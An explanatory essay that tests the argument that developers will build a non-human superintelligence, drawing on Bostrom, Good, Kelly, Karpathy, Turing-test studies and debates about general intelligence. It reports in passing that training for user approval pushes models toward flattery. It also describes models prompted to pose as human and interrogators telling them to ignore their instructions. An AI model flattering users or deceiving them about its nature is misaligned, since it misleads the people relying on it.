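# Is a non-human superintelligence inevitable? The argument that developers will fill an empty niche

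## The question and the argument in outline

The niche-filling argument holds that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) will inevitably build a superintelligence that does not think like a human. Some eight billion people already supply human thinking, and a machine that thought just as people do would add to that supply. A machine that thought differently could do work that nobody does now, and its owner would at first have no competitors. Developers pursue such rewards, so, the argument goes, one of them will eventually build such a machine, and it will surpass us.

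The argument has no single author, and one of the writers who contributed most to it rejects the conclusion. It has five premises:

1. The possibility premise: it is possible to build general minds that think unlike humans.
2. The value premise: such minds would do valuable work that neither people nor human-like machines can do.
3. The filling premise: developers build what fills a paying niche.
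4. The superiority premise: the mind that fills the niche would be superintelligent, and not only different.
5. The no-barrier premise: no limit, cost or decision keeps the niche empty for good.

Conclusion: a non-human superintelligence is inevitable.

Under the possibility and value premises, developers have something to build and a reason to want it, and under the filling premise, somebody builds it. Together, these three premises imply at most that somebody will make a useful machine with an unfamiliar way of thinking, which might be no more than a very odd specialist. The superiority premise is needed to conclude that the machine would be a superintelligence. This step is easy to miss because everyday speech doesn't clearly separate being able to do what we cannot from being cleverer than we are. A bat finds moths in the dark by their echoes, which no person can do, but nobody thinks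 the bat is superhuman. The claim that a non-human superintelligence is inevitable then depends entirely on the no-barrier premise.

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions require superior ability across a broad range of fields, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify.

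Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can hold a conversation in real time with the scientific community. This exclusion matters for the niche-filling argument because an organisation of ordinary people might do the imagined machine's work, and so take its niche, without any superintelligence coming into existence.

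Bostrom's definition leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious. A human mind running at a million times its normal speed might meet it, so "non-human" is a separate requirement. The word refers to how a mind works, however it looks or sounds. A program with a warm voice and good manners is humanoid in manner but may work nothing like a human mind. A "niche", in this argument, is work that people would value but that no existing human or machine can do. "Inevitable" means that something will happen eventually on any realistic course of events, whatever anyone decides. The argument sets no date, so failed forecasts don't refute it, but this also makes it hard to test.

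### Where the parts come from

The idea of the superior machine goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". His argument is the oldest support for the superiority premise, since it explains how a machine that was good at designing machines could become better at everything else.

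Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. He is also an awkward precedent for an argument about minds unlike ours, because he expected engineers to surpass the human mind by understanding it better. He wrote that designing the machine requires understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how assemblies of brain cells hold meaning and memory.

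The classic statement of the claim that nobody can prevent superhuman intelligence is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He called its arrival "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, because whoever forbids it only lets someone else get there first. Unlike most people who call it inevitable, he also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

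Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, supplied the idea that people will pay for difference itself. In an October 2014 *Wired* article, which History of Information's *Three Breakthroughs* excerpts at length, he predicted that the alienness of AI would become more valuable than its speed or power. He went further in early 2015, when the website Edge asked many writers and scientists a question about thinking machines. Kelly answered that our most important thinking machines will be those "that think what we can't think". Commercial incentives would spread cheap machine intelligence everywhere, he wrote, but the bigger payoff would come from inventing new kinds of it. He put the chance that people would manufacture an alien intelligence within two hundred years at "almost 100%" and proposed calling the results artificial aliens.

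This is most of the niche-filling argument, but Kelly does not accept its conclusion. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which appeared on his website The Technium and, in 2017, in *Wired*, he still called alienness the "chief asset" of AI and looked forward to many hundreds of new species of thinking. He expected none of them to be general-purpose or superhuman, because he thought intelligence has many dimensions and no one mind will lead on all of them. He considered the chance of a superhuman AI remote but greater than zero.

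So someone can accept some of the premises and reject others, as Kelly does. He accepts the value premise, the filling premise and half of the possibility premise, since he thinks minds unlike ours are possible but general minds are not. He rejects the superiority premise. On his view, the world would fill with strange specialists, each better than us at something. A new machine that does something no person can do, however impressive, is therefore evidence for the premises Kelly accepts, but may be no evidence at all for the superiority premise.

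The most recent contribution concerns the possibility premise. In *The space of minds*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a large space of possible minds in which all animal minds, including ours, form one small cloud. He argues that today's language models are humanity's "first contact" with something outside that cloud, because of how developers make them. If he is right, minds unlike those of humans and other animals already exist, though nobody has yet shown that such minds can be fully general.

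### How developers make present systems

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. Developers collect an enormous amount of text written by people and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 1.6 if it was 0.2. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts every weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

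Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. To keep lowering the penalty, the network has to learn spelling and grammar, then facts and styles, and eventually some of the reasoning behind the text, because all of these help it predict the next word. Researchers often report the average penalty as perplexity, which converts it into a number of choices. A perplexity of 4 means that the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

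Training a model only to predict text produces what Karpathy describes as a statistical imitator of whatever is in the text. To turn the imitator into a product, developers train it further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for results rather than from examples. The model attempts a problem many times, and a checker scores each attempt, for instance by running the program the model wrote or comparing its answer with a known one. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Finally, according to Karpathy, companies choose between versions of a model by trying them out on users at scale and seeing which brings more people back each day, a pressure he thinks leads to flattery. After that, the weights are fixed, so an ordinary model does not keep learning from its conversations as a person would.

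These stages differ in how closely they tie a model to human habits. Predicting human text trains it to express things as people do and, to some unknown extent, to think as they do. Rewarding results reinforces any method that passes the check, including one that no person has ever used. Karpathy holds that most of the training signal still comes from human text, and he concedes that this muddles the contact with a non-animal mind. How non-human the systems are therefore depends partly on the mix of training, which the companies that train them control.

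By the end of 2026 a system of this type had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers that no human had managed to prove. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified it a day later, though IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge writes, in an account reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove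 the Riemann Hypothesis*, that he brought the project to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the finish. The proof is strong evidence of great ability in a field where a machine can check the answers, but much weaker evidence about other fields. Understanding AI raises the possibility that such ability does not carry far beyond mathematics and programming. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, still found that general-purpose systems make basic errors in projects with many steps and generate false information. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and no AI system has developed its own successor without people, which Good's explosion requires.

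### Four ways the argument could fail

Objections from limits bear mainly on the superiority premise. Perhaps no mind can be far better than the best people at nearly everything, or perhaps one can, but extra thinking soon stops helping because the next step has to wait for laboratory experiments. Even Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, who holds that superintelligence is arriving, grants part of this. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as listing experimentation among the remaining gaps, along with specialised know-how and what he calls plumbing.

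A machine can be possible and useful and still not be worth its price, and the filling premise covers only profitable niches. Even a low price is too much if a narrow tool, a team of people, or a person with good software does the work well enough for less. The Riemann proof looks like the best example so far of work that people could not do alone, but it came from a mathematician and a machine together, a pairing that the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes as "centaur science". If such pairs are good enough, the world has less need of a superintelligence.

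Other critics doubt that there is any alternative to a human-like mind. The human mind is the only universally accepted example of broad general intelligence, and language models get their breadth largely from human writing. Perhaps any mind that can deal with almost everything must resemble ours in the ways that matter, or perhaps developers just don't know how to build another kind. In either case the possibility premise fails. Developers might still build a superintelligence, but it would be a faster and more knowledgeable version of the human mind, so the argument would be wrong only in concluding that it would be non-human.

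The remaining objection accepts that developers could build a non-human superintelligence and would profit from it, but denies that they must. At the end of November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) attributes to its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The essay proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, measured by perplexity and other tests, and declares that the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. A week earlier, News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026) reports, Wang had criticized as "lazy thinking" the view that superintelligence is inevitable and only its safety remains to be solved.

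Both companies are still building AI. In its essay, OpenAI calls it imperative to keep making smarter AI, and complains that it paused work on its most capable models in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories were keeping to comparable standards. That is the pressure Vinge described, although the pause also shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up an advantage for a while. The proposed limits would rise as confidence in safety grows, so they would only delay the filling of the niche. The no-barrier premise is false only if something keeps the niche empty permanently.

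## What makes a machine mind non-human

In everyday talk, "non-human" may describe a machine's body, material, history, manner or way of working, and a machine can be strange in one of these respects and familiar in the others.

A machine mind can differ from a human one in five respects that matter here. Bodily form is the shape of its body, if it has one. Material is what it is made of, such as living cells or silicon chips. The internal mechanism is the series of steps that takes it from a question to an answer. The pressures that shaped it are whatever determined which versions survived. For a person these are natural selection and upbringing, and for a program they are training and the market. Outward behaviour is everything an observer can notice without looking inside.

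The table compares six cases with a human being. A whole-brain emulation would be a program that simulates one person's brain closely enough to respond as that person would; nobody has made one. AlphaZero, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The table includes a corporation because an organisation can do things that no individual can.

| Case | Bodily form | Material | Mechanism | Pressures | Behaviour |
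|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain emulation | None, unless someone supplies a body | Unlike | Like | Like | Like |
| Humanoid robot driven by a language model | Like | Unlike | Unlike in its parts, disputed in its methods | Mixed | Like in speech |
| AlphaZero | None | Unlike | Unlike | Unlike | Ordinary games, often in an unfamiliar style |
| Language model in conversation | None | Unlike | Unlike in its parts, disputed in its methods | Mixed | Like in short exchanges |
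| Octopus | Unlike | Like | Neurons, very differently arranged | Like in kind | Mostly unlike |
| Corporation | None | People, records and software | Human thinking under rules that no single head contains | Markets and law | Mixed |

A mind can be non-human in some respects and human in others. An emulation of a human brain would differ from a person only in form and material. A robot and a chat program that run the same network differ only in body. Octopuses have the same sort of cells as we do, and natural selection shaped them too, but their ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago and most of their neurons are in their arms.

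Behaviour is a particularly poor guide to mechanism. In February 1996 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, saw IBM's computer Deep Blue offer a pawn and called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought that no computer could see the long-term value of damaging an opponent's pawn formation. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that Deep Blue had no feeling for pawn formations. It searched an enormous number of continuations and scored the positions with a fairly simple evaluator, and the sacrifice scored highest. It is much less likely that the same mechanism would produce different behaviour, since an exact copy in the same circumstances would behave the same way.

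How closely a machine must copy a person to work like one depends on what counts as mechanism. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, cite a remark by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat". If every physical detail counts, only a replica of a person works like a person, and even the emulation is non-human. But if only inputs and outputs count, Deep Blue played that pawn as a human would. A useful comparison of mechanisms needs a level of detail between these two, chosen to suit the purpose of the comparison.

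### The space of possible minds

Many writers who expect minds unlike ours picture a large space of possible minds in which humanity occupies a small corner. The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the computer scientist Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The structure of the space of possible minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for one boundary between things with and without minds. He proposed to classify systems, from thermostats through bacteria and animals to computer programs, by what they can and can't do, and to explain what gives each its abilities. He expected to find many divisions and "not two but many extremes". He could classify systems this way without estimating how much of the space each kind takes up. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, adopts Sloman's phrase and includes extraterrestrial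 minds, kinds of evolved intelligence that never arose on Earth, and every AI that people might build.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes the claim about size most clearly in his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, now online at Read the Sequences. He draws all of humanity as a tiny dot, because a species that reproduces sexually has to share one brain design. He surrounds the dot with an ellipse of minds cleverer than ours that we would still recognise as people, then a wider region of whatever those minds might grow into, and then a sphere of all possible minds. He infers that "AI" doesn't name a natural kind as "human" does. He writes that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, since people and petunias share an ancestor and the molecular machinery they inherited from it.

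Yudkowsky supports this by counting possible minds. If we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about all minds has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that some mind has a given property has as many chances to be true. So we should distrust claims that all minds do something or that none do.

The count is weaker than it looks, because a large number of possible exceptions does not make a general claim false. For example, there are infinitely many computer programs, and none can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The count also covers descriptions, most of which describe nothing that works. Readers who commented on the copy of the essay entitled *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* raised other objections. One asked what "a mind" meant, given that the essay counted the human brain,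 excluded evolution and left a famous theoretical agent undecided. Another, Phil Goetz, accepted that the space is very large but objected to the petunia comparison. He pointed out that the word "the" appears in both *Hamlet* and an English restaurant menu, but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like the menu than like a foreign play.

"Small" also has no meaning without a way to measure the space. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as software and concludes that there are infinitely many. The items on an infinite list can't all have the same positive weight if the weights must add up to one. To say what share of the space is human, one must therefore cut the list off, as Yudkowsky does, or give some minds more weight than others.

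If we cut the list off at programs of length *n*, we can estimate the share that run a certain mind. Suppose the shortest program for that mind takes *m* bits, where *m* is much smaller than *n*. We can pad it with bits that it ignores in about 2^(*n* − *m*) ways, and each padded version runs the same mind, so the mind's share of the list is about 2^(−*m*). The share halves with every extra bit the mind needs, so simple programs dominate the list and any complicated mind is extremely rare. Counting all eight billion living people instead of one hardly changes this, because eight billion is only about 2^33. But octopus minds are also extremely rare on this measure, and so are minds in general, since nearly every long string of bits doesn't run any mind. To judge how unusual human-like minds are, we need their proportion among general minds, and nobody knows how common either group is.

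For an argument about what developers will build, it is more relevant to weight each possible mind by how likely they are to build it. That could make the human region large. Present developers train on much the same human writing and mostly use the same basic network design, the transformer, so their products probably cluster together and lie much closer to us than a random draw from Yudkowsky's sphere would. Distance, like size, depends on how we measure it. An octopus is closer to us than a language model is if we compare cells, but much further away if we compare conversation.

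So the map cannot show that an alien mind is likely, but it offers some support for the more modest claim that human minds are not the only possible ones. The possibility premise needs only one general mind unlike ours that developers can reach. Yudkowsky concludes that almost any logically consistent property belongs to some mind in the space, which leaves open whether anyone could find that mind or afford to build it.

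Karpathy's essay avoids some of these difficulties by focusing on the pressures that shape a mind. He describes animals as products of a dangerous physical world. Natural selection gave them drives for self-preservation, status and reproduction, along with fear, anger and curiosity, and social life made them devote much of their thinking to each other. Language models developed under pressure to predict text, solve problems and win users' approval. He lists other differences, such as material and learning algorithm, but thinks the difference in objective matters most because it determines where a system ends up as optimisation continues. He thinks it also explains why models' abilities are so uneven. An animal that fails at any vital task dies, so evolution favours all-round competence, whereas a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" can remain in use.

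That example is not ideal, because a language model receives tokens rather than letters, so the task would be awkward for it whatever pressures had shaped it. The inference from pressures to mechanism has a larger gap, since predicting human writing well might require something like the human procedures that produced it. In that case, commercial pressure would have recreated part of what evolution made. Different pressures are a reason to expect different methods, but it takes evidence to show whether the methods do differ.

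### How human today's models seem

Most of the evidence so far is about behaviour. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first with 126 psychology undergraduates and then with 158 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants. Interrogators saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes.

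A machine's win rate is the percentage of games in which the interrogator took it for the human, so guessing would give 50%. Every model received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background information such as recent news. Some also received a persona prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. To check that interrogators could spot a machine at all, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the test with 205 people and games fixed at fifteen minutes, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5.

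| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | |
| LLaMa 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over the real person in nearly three out of four games. This is stronger evidence than LLaMa's results, which are mostly near 50%, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. LLaMa's 45% comes from 108 games, so by the usual margin of error its true rate among undergraduates could be anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

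The details of the games cast doubt on how well the test measures thinking. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a trick, such as ordering the witness to ignore its instructions. They were also relatively accurate when they noticed that a witness didn't know something, so a capable machine had to hide what it knew. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude for an AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and concede that the real people might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to play an introverted teenager too.

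Follow-ups in 2026 have made the picture more mixed. According to *Who are you?* (2026), a study of machine imitation, success depends heavily on the prompt. In earlier work by Jones and Bergen, the best prompt for GPT-4 reached only 49.7%, against 66% for human participants. *Who are you?* also notes that Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as when a man impersonated a woman in the game, and that he set no pass mark of 50%.

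Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that talk aloud, human judges correctly classified 84% of the dialogues between a person and a machine, but misclassified 30% of the dialogues between two humans. The largest comparison, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), went beyond conversation. It collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, such as captioning images, associating words and estimating colours. It then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, and reports that the gap between humans and machines is narrowing.

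All of these studies test whether a machine can pass for a person. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, introduced Centaur, a model meant to get closer to thought by predicting what people decide. The team further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing over ten million human choices. Each transcript described one participant's whole session in plain words, and the model learned to predict the next choice. The team kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones. Centaur predicted the choices of participants in the test data well, across tasks involving memory, learning and gambling, and its internal activity matched recordings of human brain activity more closely than it had before the extra training. The team presented Centaur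 as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

A task that Centaur's critics use shows why accurately predicting human choices doesn't establish that a program thinks like a human. In the "two-step" task, a participant chooses between two options. Each usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally to the other's, and the second stage may give a reward. Suppose an option leads to its less likely stage and the participant wins. Someone who just repeats rewarded choices will pick the same option again, while someone who understands the layout will switch, because the other option leads to the winning stage more often. Psychologists infer from such choices how much a person is planning. A program could reproduce the choices by planning, or it could have learned the pattern of human answers without planning.

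Da Pelo and colleagues tested this with other language models that had no special training on the task and received only a description of its structure. These models predicted human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Models without Centaur's extra training also aligned closely with brain scans. The critics call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer the same mechanism from the same answers, and they point out that the training rewarded Centaur only for agreeing with people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that no human produced.

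As critics say, Centaur's predictions can't show that it thinks as people do. But if many mechanisms could produce the same choices, a human-like one is among them, so the choices can't rule it out either. Da Pelo and colleagues also judge how closely a system's structure matches the mind's, and present language models do badly on that. Their parts are certainly unlike those of brains, but whether they have arrived at some of our methods is still unsettled, and good conversation and good predictions aren't enough to settle it.

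### The sense that the argument needs

Bodily form makes no difference to the niche-filling argument. Putting a human mind in a metal box, or giving a strange mind a friendly face, doesn't change how it thinks. The material a mind runs on could matter commercially, because an emulation of a human mind on fast hardware might do a year's work in a day and people might pay well for that, but it would still only add to the supply of human thinking. The pressures that shape a mind matter because developers can change them in the hope of getting a different mind, but customers don't pay for a mind's history.

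Behaviour includes both manner and results, and the value premise depends on a machine's results being different from a person's, because customers pay for results. The Turing test is mostly about manner, and a machine that chats like a teenager may also solve problems that no person can solve. Centaur is close to the opposite of what the premise requires, because its developers trained it to choose what people would choose, including their mistakes.

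The argument therefore needs a machine mind to be non-human in its mechanism, specifically in its methods: how it represents a problem, what it tries and how it recognises an answer. Different methods can make new results possible, whereas a change of material alone can do so only by adding speed or scale. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (2025) makes the familiar comparison with aircraft, which outperform birds by using fixed wings instead of flapping. Birds can also do things that airliners can't, such as landing on a branch. A different method likewise brings different strengths and weaknesses. It adds nothing if it reaches the same answers as people at the same cost, and it fills a niche only if some of its strengths are worth paying for.

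By this standard, present systems give the possibility premise less support than Karpathy's talk of first contact suggests. No person had reached the result in the Riemann proof, but that doesn't show whether Claude used unfamiliar methods or familiar ones at enormous length. AlphaZero's method is plainly not ours, since it learned without human games and examines thousands of positions for each move, but it can only play three board games. Language models can do a much wider range of things, mostly because they learned from human writing.

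## Can one mind be smarter than another in every way?

Under the superiority premise, the mind that fills the niche would be far better than the best people at virtually everything. This assumes that one mind can be smarter than another overall, much as one person can be taller than another. On The Technium, Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity.

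Kelly's evidence comes mostly from animals. If intelligence were a single scale, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla on it, and nobody has found such a ranking. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but in other respects its mind is much weaker than ours. Kelly thinks every mind is a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and that machines fit the pattern. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and a search engine stores billions of pages, but nobody calls either superhuman, because people do so many other things better.

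Kelly also denies that human minds are general. Evolution shaped them for survival on this planet, and he thinks they occupy only a corner of the space of possible minds. He doesn't expect AI to be general either, because he thinks the engineer's rule that you can't optimise everything at once also applies to minds. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs passably but none as well as the proper tool. He says some machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but no single machine will do everything better, just as no single machine built since the industrial revolution beats an average person at every physical task. He concludes that these machines will be "extra-human", meaning outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

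A single number tells us something about a person's intelligence, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor. But it is risky to apply the same number to machines, as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*. A person who does well on an IQ test can do more than answer IQ questions, but a program could consist only of routines for answering them. It might get a respectable score and be next to useless at anything else.

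### Comparing minds that have several abilities

If intelligence has many dimensions, we can rank some pairs of minds but not others. Suppose there are only three abilities, each scored out of ten, and we compare a human with two machines.

| Mind | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
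| Machine A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| Machine B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Machine A is much better than the human at two things and much worse at the third. If all three abilities matter equally, A averages 6.7 and the human averages 5. If the third ability gets 60% of the weight, A's average falls to 4.8 and the human's stays at 5. The human scores higher whenever the third ability's weight is above four-sevenths (about 57%). So there is no fact about whether A is smarter than the human until somebody decides how much each ability matters. Kelly is right about machines like A, and every AI system he mentions is like A.

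Machine B is better than the human at all three abilities, so its average is higher however we weight them, in this case by two points. B dominates the human, which means that it is at least as good at everything and better at something. We can establish dominance without a common scale, because we only need to know which mind is better at each ability, not whether a 7 in language is worth as much as a 7 in geometry. "Smarter than humans" therefore has a clear meaning when it describes B.

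Bostrom defines superintelligence as a slightly relaxed form of dominance by a large margin. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, and "domains of interest" limits the comparison to things that matter to somebody. The superiority premise is therefore meaningful, and Kelly's claim that no machine will be better at everything is a prediction that could be false.

Kelly supports the prediction with the engineer's trade-off, but a trade-off only prevents a designer from improving everything with fixed resources. Machine B loses to A on two abilities, as Kelly would expect of a generalist, but still beats the human on every ability. A superintelligence has to outdo people, not the best specialist machine at each job. The human mind is also a compromise, in a brain that runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can use many millions. More power would not help if abilities have a ceiling near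 the human level, but that is a separate objection. Kelly's comparison with physical machines is better evidence for his prediction. Engineers have had two centuries to build one machine that beats the human body at everything, and they have built cranes, cars and lathes instead, presumably because separate machines do the work more cheaply.

The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, treats each kind of intelligence as a vector, an arrow whose direction represents the mix of abilities and whose length represents how strong they are. The vectors for planning programs, language models and people all point in different directions. Togelius answers the question of when AI will surpass human intelligence by saying that "it did so long time ago, many times, and it never will". Machines passed us years ago at calculating, planning and recalling facts, but he thinks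 it extremely unlikely that any machine will have exactly our vector.

"Never" doesn't follow from this. Imagine a machine C that scores 9, 7 and 6. Its arrow points in a different direction from the human's 5, 5 and 5, but it is ahead on every ability. A machine can surpass us without resembling us, which is what the niche-filling argument claims. Togelius is more convincing when he describes how uneven existing machines are. DeepMind's classic game-playing programs needed the equivalent of 38 days of play to learn each Atari game, which a person can usually learn in less than an hour, and a small change, such as different colours, left them unable to play. Language models have fixed weights, so they have to leave themselves notes instead of forming new memories. But some of his evidence dated quickly. In April 2026 he called language models "atrociously bad" at playing video games, and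 by September the best of them scored over 60% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

Togelius wants researchers to encourage the difference. He wants them to build AI for tasks that people can't or won't do, such as trading shares faster than any person can or interpreting reflected Wi-Fi signals. He also wants them to stop trying to give language models the continual learning that people have, partly because "we want to matter". These proposals would produce machines like A and keep them that way. They also point to a gap in the niche-filling argument, because a customer who wants work that people can't do has no obvious reason to pay for improvements in Ability 3, which people already supply. If a person works with A and each does what they do best, the pair scores 9, 9 and 5, which beats machine B when the abilities are weighted equally. The superiority premise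 therefore requires developers to have another reason to improve a machine where it is weakest.

### The dispute over whether humans are general

Kelly's claim that human minds are not general gained prominent support in February 2026. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human intelligence is a collection of specialised abilities that evolution tuned for survival. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years, is a co-author. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They also say that walking seems easy to us because evolution perfected it, but is hard for machines. In their view, we seem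 general to ourselves because we can't perceive our blind spots.

They also appeal to a mathematical theorem. Wolpert and Macready, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, considered algorithms that look for the highest or lowest value of a function by trying one point after another. They proved that all such algorithms perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible functions. To state this precisely, take a finite set of points, a finite set of possible values, and any two algorithms *a* and *b* that never try the same point twice. Then for every number of trials *m* and every sequence of values *d*,

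Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

Both sums run over every possible function *f*. P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) is the probability that algorithm *a*, after *m* trials on *f*, has seen exactly the values *d* in that order. So any measure of success that depends only on the values seen has the same average for both algorithms.

A small example shows why. Suppose each of three closed boxes either contains a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever two they open and whether or not they choose the second based on what was in the first.

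Goldfeder and colleagues state the theorem more loosely, saying that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. They infer that nobody can build a system that is good at everything computable. That may be true, but it doesn't count against superintelligence. The theorem gives every function equal weight, and nearly all possible functions have no pattern, so the points already tried give no clue about the next one. The problems people care about are full of patterns. Averaged over all possible functions, a brilliant scientist would search no better than someone who guessed at random. Scientists still do better than random guessers on real problems, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that does better than scientists on those problems.

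Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources, though they present this as a restatement of the theorem. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This argument is stronger, but a superintelligence needs to cover only a finite list of domains, and what it learns in one may help in another. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together helps when the tasks share a structure and hurts when they compete for capacity. How much valuable tasks have in common is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse than a specialist at each, unless it develops specialised parts internally. That exception matters because a machine with many specialised parts could still be one mind. They describe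 the brain itself as "a system of systems".

They propose a goal for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), that is closer to superintelligence than their criticism of generality suggests. SAI would be able to adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and also to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. The part about tasks outside the human domain almost describes the unfilled niche. People who deny that intelligence can be general can therefore still aim for a machine that surpasses us at anything we can do.

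SAI falls short of Bostrom's definition, because a machine can be able to learn any task without being able to do them all. A machine that took months to learn each skill and lost the previous one would be a specialist in one skill at a time, while one that took a minute would differ little in practice from machine B. Goldfeder and colleagues also restrict SAI to tasks with "utility" but leave open what counts as useful, so somebody still has to choose the weights.

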